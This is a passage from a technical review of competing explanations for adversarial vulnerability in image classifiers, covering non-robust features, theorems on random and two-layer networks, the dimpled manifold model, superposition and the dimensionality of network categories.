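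The result is still far below that of adversarial training. Part of the gap comes from training on rebuilt images and testing on real ones. In one version of the experiment, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 was 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on real photographs. The procedure also needs an adversarially trained network, so it doesn't avoid adversarial training. But the experiment shows that changing the training images alone can make ordinary training produce a much more robust network.

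### Training images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues made another training set by altering only the faint patterns in each CIFAR-10 image. They changed each image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 to make an ordinary network give a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. They trained a new network on this set, which looks to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

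In one version, they chose the wrong labels at random. In the other, they gave every image the label of the next class on the list, so all dogs were labelled "frog" and all frogs were labelled "horse". A network that learned the visible content of this second set would call every dog in the test set a frog and score close to zero.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
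|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Changes to its images were limited to an L2 norm of 3. Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks learned a good deal about real photographs from both altered sets.

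The version with shifted labels is the stricter test. With random labels, visible features don't favour any label at first, but the attack can push them slightly toward the assigned one, and a network could learn from that slight push. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the shifted version partly to rule this out, since its visible features point firmly to the wrong class.

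They also checked whether the new network had learned the shifted labels. It gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When they built the training set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small changes couldn't reverse the features that the adversarially trained network uses, so the new network learned from the visible content.

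Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the alterations contain patterns that predict the labels of real photographs, though critics have proposed other interpretations of the experiments.

The shifted-label result also helps address a flaw that Goh found in the definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose a feature mixes something robust and useful, such as the colour of the sky, with a fragile pattern that predicts nothing. The mixture counts as useful because the sky colour correlates with the label, and as non-robust because an attacker can reverse the mixture by changing the fragile pattern. But a network trained on shifted labels couldn't learn the right answers from such a mixture, because the attack would leave the sky colour paired with the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from fragile patterns that are predictive on their own.

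### Why attacks carry over to other networks

If the fragile patterns are present in photographs generally, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, even from different photographs. In the toy model, for example, pushing every weak feature toward the wrong class fools any classifier that relies on those features, whichever sample it learned from.

The account also predicts which networks will share weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The better a design did on real test images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that design. Five designs is a small sample, but other evidence fits the pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer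 to other networks, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify real images.

Attacks might also transfer between image networks partly because the networks compress similar data in similar ways. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data that made them store more concepts than they had internal dimensions. The stored concepts overlapped, so a change aimed at one also affected others. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the networks had arranged their concepts differently, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data had led them to nearly the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues present this explanation as a complement to the features account, and we can't tell from transfer alone how much each mechanism contributes.

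### A human choice of distance

Whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on which changes people choose to permit. Ilyas and colleagues studied this in a model where two classes follow bell curves with opposite means and the same spread. The best classifier in effect measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction, while an L2 budget treats all directions alike. They proved that the classifier's vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two measures. For a given total variance, this vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction.

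Suppose each image has two measurements, brightness and texture. Brightness averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Texture separates the classes better because its averages are four standard deviations from the midpoint, while those of brightness are two. But a change of 0.4 turns the typical texture of one class into that of the other. The best classifier for this data uses both measurements, and a change of 0.25 moves a typical image to its boundary. A classifier that used brightness alone would be less accurate, but moving a typical image to its boundary would take a change of 2.

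In this model, adversarial training learns the correct class averages but overestimates how noisy texture is, and does so more as the budget grows. Ilyas and colleagues see adversarial training as a way to build in a human preference about which features to use. Without it, nothing leads a classifier to discount a predictive pattern just because people can't see it. The same applies to a learned judge of text that picks up surface cues.

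*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may have trouble with these patterns because our eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because we can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image. In that case, some of the patterns might be good evidence. This possibility matters in medicine, because *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such patterns are common in biomedical images.

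A network's decisions are also harder to explain when it relies on such patterns. Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the loss. The maps followed edges and other visible parts of the image for adversarially trained networks, but looked like noise for ordinary ones. An explanation that showed only recognisable shapes would leave out part of what an ordinary network uses.

### What the account does not claim

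Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples come from overfitting or high-dimensional geometry, and they cite Nakkiran's examples as a case that doesn't involve useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fixing every bug would not be enough, because a network without bugs could still rely on fragile features that predict the label.

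"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that the geometric theorems are an incomplete explanation, since adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on the same image sets. But the two accounts are compatible. Where a theorem applies, it limits how far the nearest error can be from an input, and the features a network has learned can help determine the direction of that error.

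Under this account, fragility can depend on both the dataset and the network. The images rebuilt with the robust filter are a counterexample to any claim that a particular network design or training algorithm causes fragility on every dataset. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that a dataset can contain useful, fragile patterns without every network learning them, and that some patterns may be learnable only by certain designs.

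## Third account: the way networks are built and trained makes them fragile

Ordinary training may produce a fragile classifier even when a robust one exists for the same data. Part of the cause would then be the network's design or the algorithm that sets its weights, because the geometry of the input space and the patterns in the data would not fully explain the fragility.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known method yields fragile classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They count human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, since people label photographs with few errors and small changes seldom fool them.

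### Networks with random weights

Training starts from random weights, and the decision boundary of an untrained network already lies close to most inputs. We can see why in a single layer that multiplies each of 3,072 input values by a random weight and adds the results. Each input value is 1 or −1, and the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3,072.

The output is typically about 1 in size, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is the list of weights, and its length is also about 1. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along the gradient is therefore enough to reduce a typical output to zero. The input has a length of √3,072, or about 55, so this change is less than 2% of that length.

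In a deeper network the gradient changes from point to point, so the argument needs three facts:

1. The output at the original input is at most a in size.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length then stays at or above 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign flips. Neither a nor C depends on the number of input values, but the length of the input grows with the square root of that number.

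Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved these facts for random convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in an image. The hardest part was showing that the gradient changes so little. They bounded the change by a product of three factors. Two of these stay constant, and the third, which depends on the gradient's largest coordinate, shrinks toward zero as the number of positions grows.

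Their theorem concerns a network with random weights that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign with probability at least 95% over the random weights. If most input values are well away from zero, this step is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the input's length and d is the number of input values. This is essentially the smallest possible distance, because even a random linear classifier needs a change of that order.

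The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the number of values stored per position doesn't grow too much between layers. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum z, must be smooth. This excludes the popular ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), but includes smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar methods would work for ReLU.

Earlier theorems covered fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that nearly the same distance is enough in ReLU networks of fixed depth whose layers get narrower. Bartlett and colleagues relaxed the condition on width in 2021. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the width condition and allowed many other activation functions.

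For convolutional networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* had already proved that adversarial examples exist without limiting the network's width. The distance in its proof was larger, and it gave no way to find the examples. But one version of the result requires only the first layer to be random, and allows any later layers whose weights are independent of it. Ordinary training breaks this independence because it adjusts all the layers together.

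These theorems concern changes in prediction rather than errors, because a random network isn't accurate. They show that networks are fragile before training, but not that they must remain fragile afterward.

### When training misses a robust solution

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and the training algorithm tends to find particular kinds of solution. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. They have mostly studied it to explain why networks do well on new data, but it can also make networks fragile.

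Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training points, each on its own axis at a distance of √d from the origin. Half the points are labelled +1 and half −1. If d is 10,000, each point is 100 from the origin, and any two are about 141 apart. A two-layer ReLU network can classify them using one hidden neuron per point, with its weights in the direction of that point.

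In a robust version of the network, each neuron has a negative bias, a constant added to its weighted sum. The neuron outputs zero unless the input lies far enough along the neuron's direction, so a small change to a training point affects only one neuron. Only a change of at least 50 can flip the network's answer.

A second version has weights half as large and no biases. It gives every training point the same score as before, +1 or −1, but each point now sits exactly at the threshold of the other 9,999 neurons. An attacker can flip a positive point by adding 0.04 along each of the 5,000 axes that belong to negative points. Each negative point's neuron then lowers the score by only 0.0004, but together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. The change has a length of about 2.8.

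Training favors small weights like those in the fragile version. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, the usual loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so the weights grow indefinitely and only their direction matters. Earlier theorems showed that this direction converges to a solution of the first-order conditions for

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point,

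where θ is the list of all weights and biases, N is the network's score and yᵢ is the label. For a linear classifier, solving this problem also maximises the distance from the training points to the boundary. In a two-layer network, smaller weights can go with a much shorter distance.

Vardi and colleagues proved that every solution of these conditions is fragile when m training points are nearly at right angles to one another and both labels are common. A single vector, added or subtracted according to the label, flips the answer on every training point. Its length is of order √(d/m), while a robust network could withstand changes of order √d. The vector depends only on the training data, so it provably transfers between all the two-layer networks that the training might produce, whatever their width or starting weights.

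The theorem covers only training points, and only relatively small datasets. For random points, m can be at most about √d, ignoring logarithms. Experiments with up to d^1.5 points suggest that the effect extends to larger datasets. In these experiments, the vector still flipped all the points with the lowest scores, which made up at least 92% of the data, and its length stayed far below √d.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new test points and larger datasets. Their data form k clusters whose centres lie √d from the origin, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. They proved that some two-layer network is accurate on such data and withstands changes of up to √d/8. The network that training converges to is also accurate, but a change of order √(d/k) flips its answer on almost every test point. It responds to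 the directions of all k clusters at once, so an attacker can flip its answer by moving the input slightly along each of them.

Changing the labels or the activation function can remove this weakness. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, in a similar setting, gradient descent moves each hidden neuron's weights toward an average of the cluster centres in one class. When they gave the network a label for each cluster instead of each class, it learned the centres separately. The resulting two-class classifier had robustness of order √d, the best possible order.

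Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two class labels but changed the activation function so that a neuron responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. With 100 clusters whose centres have length 1, a classifier that uses the average of each class can be fooled by a change of about 0.1, while one that uses each cluster's centre separately withstands changes of up to about 0.7. They proved this for classifiers constructed by hand. The claim that training produces these classifiers is partly conjecture, though their experiments support it.

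In these settings the fragility comes from the training set-up, because the same inputs allow a robust network and modest changes to the set-up can produce one. But photographs don't form neat clusters at right angles to one another, so we can't infer from these results how much of the fragility of image classifiers has the same cause.

### Robust learning may be computationally hard

For clustered data, anyone who knows the cluster centres can write down a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where a robust classifier is much harder to find.

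They first showed that lack of data is unlikely to be the obstacle. If a finite list of candidates includes a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to pick it out grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 2^d candidates requires a number of examples proportional to d. But checking every candidate could take time exponential in d.

In their task, the robust difference between the two classes lies in a hidden, randomly oriented subspace. The classes are far apart there, but each resembles a bell curve so closely that the subspace can't be found from simple averages over the data. A linear classifier can still separate the classes accurately without using the subspace, but small changes to its inputs make it fail.

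The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. These include logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many averages to learn a robust classifier for this task, even if the error in each average is exponentially small. The proof does not cover nearest-neighbour methods, but Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail too. The result shows that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning, but because the task is artificial, it does not show that this is true for photographs.

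### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how training shapes the decision boundary. It starts from the observation that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

Shamir and colleagues trained a network to separate clusters of red and blue points on a flat sheet inside a box. The boundary it learned lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones. A vertical wall between the colours would also have separated them, while staying far from most points.

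In their account, training first pulls the boundary close to the sheet and then makes shallow dimples in the boundary around the training points. Shallow dimples are easier to form if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a tiny perpendicular step. Such a step doesn't lead toward real images of the other class, which would explain why adversarial changes usually look like noise.

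They tested this by measuring the distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. It was already small before training began, as expected from the theorems on random networks.

They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, to approximate the surface of natural images. Attacks that had to leave this surface needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted ones, while attacks that had to stay on it needed much larger changes, often meaningful to a viewer, such as shortening a plane's wings to make it look like a bird.

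Shamir and colleagues consider their model compatible with the account based on non-robust features, and they associate those features with directions that leave the surface. But they think adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples, whereas Ilyas and colleagues hold that it makes the network rely on different features. Shamir and colleagues leave open why attacks transfer between networks.

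More recent measurements support one part of this picture and count against another. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually close in the directions between these too. For an ordinary network, the changes needed to reach the boundary became noticeable to a viewer only beyond about the 50th direction. A boundary that runs along the surface of natural images would also be close in many directions.

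Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. Shamir and colleagues had expected deeper dimples to require sharper turns, so the flattening is hard to reconcile with that part of their model. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did.

### Compression and superposition

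A network can also be fragile because it compresses its input. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) studies a classifier that receives only M random weighted sums of N input values. To make one input pass for another of a different class, an attacker only has to match the second input's M sums, not all N of its values. The required change is about √(M/N) times the distance between the two inputs, or about a tenth of that distance when N is 3,072 and M is 31.

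This theorem describes a random linear compression, not a trained one. In a University of Iowa statement (2026) about a newer study, Ziqing Lu attributes the fragility of trained networks to similar compression as well as to non-robust features.

Compression can also make a network's internal features overlap. A feature is a concept the network represents as a direction in its internal space. Superposition means storing more features than the space has dimensions, so some directions can't be at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that their small models became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

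The overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

Suppose a network stores evidence for four classes in two dimensions, with class 1 pointing east, class 2 north, class 3 west and class 4 south. Its score for class 1 is then the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and its score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. This works well if opposite classes rarely appear together.

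| | Class 1 evidence | Class 2 evidence | Class 3 evidence | Class 4 evidence | Class 1 score | Class 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Changed input | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the change, so the true label is the same, but the network now outputs class 2. Half of the effect comes from changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which is irrelevant to the choice between 1 and 2.

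Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective change for small linear networks of this kind. It changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how much that class's direction aligns with the target class's direction minus the original class's direction. Gradient attacks found changes that closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

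The formula depends only on the angles between directions, so rotating a network's whole internal space leaves the best attack unchanged. This explains why attacks transferred far more often when correlations in the data had led separate networks to similar arrangements, as described earlier. When the classes were correlated only in pairs, the data partly determined the arrangement, and 33% of attacks transferred, between the extremes of 5% and 98%.

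Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they used the angles between class directions to predict how the attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The table shows how well these predictions correlated with the actual effects.

| Dimensions per class in the narrow layer | CIFAR-10 correlation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 correlation | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
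|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.48 | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.42 | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.34 | 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10, interference between classes best matched the attacks in a network with poor accuracy and only two dimensions for ten classes. Without a narrow layer, the correlation depended on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from a weak 0.14 to 0.79.

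*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) studies toy models and a ResNet-18 and concludes that superposition is "at least one causal factor" in adversarial vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues also claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that all vulnerability requires it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* complicates the link by reporting that adversarial training can increase the number of features a network effectively stores while making it more robust.

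### Which networks the results cover

The theorems on what training converges to stop at two layers, while the results on deep trained networks are measurements.

| Source | Networks or algorithms | Weights | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth activation | Random | Theorem |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Random | Theorem |
| Vardi and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | Trained | Theorem for training points, plus experiments |
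| Frei and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | Trained | Theorem for test points in clusters |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Any statistical query algorithm | Learned | Theorem for one artificial task |
| Shamir and colleagues | Small networks and deep image networks | Trained | Measurements |
| Paiton and colleagues | Deep image networks | Trained | Measurements |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Small linear networks | Trained | Formula for the best attack, plus experiments |
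| Stevinson and colleagues | Vision transformers | Trained | Correlations |

The proofs that a robust network exists also apply only to artificial data. Human vision is still the main evidence that a much more robust classifier is possible for photographs, but it isn't evidence that gradient descent could find one.

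## Fourth account: a network's categories are far larger than human ones

Human vision is far more robust than image networks, so a network's categories must differ from human ones in some important way. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the main difference is size. The images that a network confidently labels "cat" include photographs of cats and a vast number of images that look like static to a person. If this set spreads through almost all of the input space, a picture of a dog or a truck will lie close to some part of it, and a small change can move the picture into the set.

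### Measuring a category

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class:

PM(c) = { x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀ }.

Here D is the number of input values, p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c given input x, and p₀ is a threshold, usually 0.9. The word "manifold" is loose, because the set need not be a smooth surface.

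To sample this set, they started from an image of noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly moved the image in the direction that raised the log-probability of the class fastest, clipping any value that left that range. They stopped when the probability passed the threshold, kept the image, and started again from new noise.

They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their main directions of variation:

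d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Equal variance in ten directions and none in any other gives a dimension of 10. Variances of 9 and 1 in two directions give 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction has most of the variance.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates a set's dimension, d, by comparing each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. The median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so when d is large the method gives only a lower bound on it.

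| Network | Input values | Participation ratio, network's category | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour dimension, network's category | Nearest-neighbour dimension, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
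| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, so any text can define a category. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as a member of a category if it scored at least 0.6. The manifold of member images for the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" was as large as those for real concepts, and samples from all of them looked like noise.

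The threshold for CLIP is so strict that the sampled sets leave out ordinary photographs of the concept. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple caption, and white noise scores about 0.25. The result shows that a search can make noise match any caption extremely well, but it is weaker evidence about which images CLIP would classify as bedrooms in normal use.

### From dimension to distance

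Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a simplified model, in which a category is a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid with a randomly placed centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

In each direction, the image and the centre differ by a random amount with variance 1/6. The ellipsoid has zero width in D − d directions, so each of these adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions together, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

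In their example, D is 3,072 and the radii range from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. A ten-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 510, almost as far as another random image, at 512. With 2,000 dimensions, the squared distance falls to 179. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. The formula gives only 11 here because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. An exact calculation of the nearest point gives about 52.

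A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still much larger than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The model therefore explains why distance falls as dimension rises, but not why adversarial changes are so small.

The fall in distance also depends on the large radii. A ball of radius 1 that spans all 3,072 dimensions would be at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than a single point would be. Dimension alone doesn't determine distance, because a set can span every dimension and still extend only a short way in each direction.

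For the same reason, a category with a high dimension doesn't necessarily have a large volume. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between network and human categories "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But the smaller cube described earlier, which covers 93% of every pixel's range, has all 3,072 dimensions and almost none of the full cube's volume. The ten CIFAR-10 categories also can't each fill most of the space, because no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes. All ten could still lie close to most images, as the geometric account predicts for regions that are not exponentially small.

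### The test on 18 networks

If high dimension causes fragility, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional categories, and those categories should lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracies ranged from 0% to more than 70%. They avoided networks that hide their gradients because these would have made the sampling much slower.

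Both predictions held. The squared distance between the starting noise and the point where the search ended was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional categories and about 600 for those with the lowest-dimensional ones. Searches that started from photographs followed the same pattern, with slightly shorter distances. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

Even the most robust networks had categories with a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs. In one network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,000 for frogs, and samples from every class looked like noise. In another with 71%, a few samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, whose categories had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In all the networks, the categories' main directions of variation matched those of photographs little better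 than chance.

These results are correlational. Nobody trained any of the networks specifically to lower the dimension of its categories, so the comparison can't show that lowering it would make a network robust. Adversarial training could change dimension and robustness separately, or it could lower the dimension by making the network robust.

The confidence threshold makes the comparison harder to interpret. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign at least 95%. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes most ordinary photographs from a robust network's categories but not from a standard network's. Some of the apparent shrinkage may come from sampling only the most extreme members of the robust networks' categories.

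Starting the search from noise also affects the results. In a standard network, the search barely moves before it reaches the chosen class, so the samples remain nearly pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. A search that has to move farther can lose more of the initial noise, which lowers the measured dimension. The method itself therefore produces part of the link between dimension and distance.

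An earlier method, from Fort, Cubuk and colleagues' *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), avoids this problem. It starts from a CIFAR-10 photograph of a different class from the category being measured, and changes the photograph only within a random flat slice of the input space. Two flat sets generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, so the size of the smallest slice that reaches the category can be used to estimate the category's dimension. For a well-trained network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach every category. The input space has 3,072 dimensions, so each category's estimated dimension is above 3,000.

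That supports the claim that standard networks have very high-dimensional categories, but Fort and colleagues found a different trend across networks. Networks that were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions had higher-dimensional categories, as did networks trained on more data. This comparison didn't include adversarial robustness, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but we can't assume that lower-dimensional categories go with every kind of robustness.

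### What people would accept

Another problem with the comparison to human categories is that Salvatore and colleagues searched the whole input space to sample a network's category, but sampled the human one from photographs. People also recognise drawings, distorted pictures and noisy photographs, most of which never appear in a standard dataset.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) provides some evidence on noisy photographs. Borji asked five people to classify CIFAR-10 images with added random noise and let them answer "cannot tell". They also classified images from an unusual attack, which alters an image by at least a given amount while keeping a network's original, correct answer. The table includes a second network's accuracy on the images with random noise.

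| L2 size of change | People, random noise | Second network, random noise | People, attacked images | Attacked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 93% | 85% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 81% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 63% | 100% |
| 8 | 44% | 15% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 5% | 14.5% | 8% | 100% |

People still recognise most photographs after a random change of size 2.5, so a human category extends some distance from each photograph in nearly every direction. By the strict definition, it also has 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio barely reflects this, because adding noise with as much total variance as the photographs would raise it only from 10 to about 40. A fair comparison would need to include every image that people accept as a cat, which would make the human figure higher than 10 or 20.

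But people and the network still differ greatly. People could identify only 8% of the most heavily attacked images, while the attacked network kept its answer on all of them with almost complete confidence. Adversarial training that gave a network 45% robust accuracy did not prevent this. The human figures are imprecise because each is based on only 12 to 40 judgements, but the fall from 85% to 8% is too large to dismiss.

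The second network also did worse than people on moderately noisy photographs. A network's category therefore differs from the human one in shape as well as size. It can leave out images that are close to a photograph and that people accept, while including distant images that people would reject.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in robust networks. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two robust ImageNet networks put in different classes, such as "lion" and "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for these 1,008 pictures.

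On pictures made so that two networks would disagree, each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Any answer a person gave matched exactly one of the two disagreeing networks, so the average across networks had to be near 50%. But a network with human-like categories could have scored well above 50%, and none of the four did.

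Comparing participants with 17 other robust networks avoids this constraint, because those networks played no part in making the pictures. The networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among participants. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a network's robust accuracy and its agreement with people. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to its training images, so it does little to determine the network's answers for pictures farther away.

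### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier whose category is too broad can keep the same answer after a change that people consider decisive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance. In the notation used earlier, the error occurs when

h(x′) = h(x) but c(x′) ≠ c(x),

so the true label changes and the classifier's answer does not.

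Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an image network that can run backward. The network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as scores for the ImageNet classes, and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. The network's accuracy on ordinary images was about 70%, similar to that of some widely used designs. A gradient search produced the same kind of failure in a standard network that can't run backward.

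Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once a few features predict the label. They propose adding a term to the loss that penalizes the network for leaving information about the class in the numbers it does not use for classification. They prove that this helps under certain assumptions about how the attacker changes the data.

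Internal layers of a network can also treat very different inputs as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues constructed inputs that produced the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could classify some of the inputs matched to early layers but performed near chance on those matched to deep layers. Adversarial training reduced this mismatch between people and networks more than the other methods tested, but didn't eliminate it.

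Excessive invariance and ordinary adversarial examples can be the same error reached from different starting points. Suppose an image looks like a dog to people, but a network labels it "cat". If we made the image from a nearby photograph of a dog, it is an ordinary adversarial example, because a small and irrelevant change flipped the network's label. If we started with a photograph of a cat and changed it until people saw a dog, the error is excessive invariance, because the network's label should have changed but stayed the same. Any region that the network and people label differently can produce both errors, and the same would be true of a learned concept of forbidden plans.

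### When robustness goes too far

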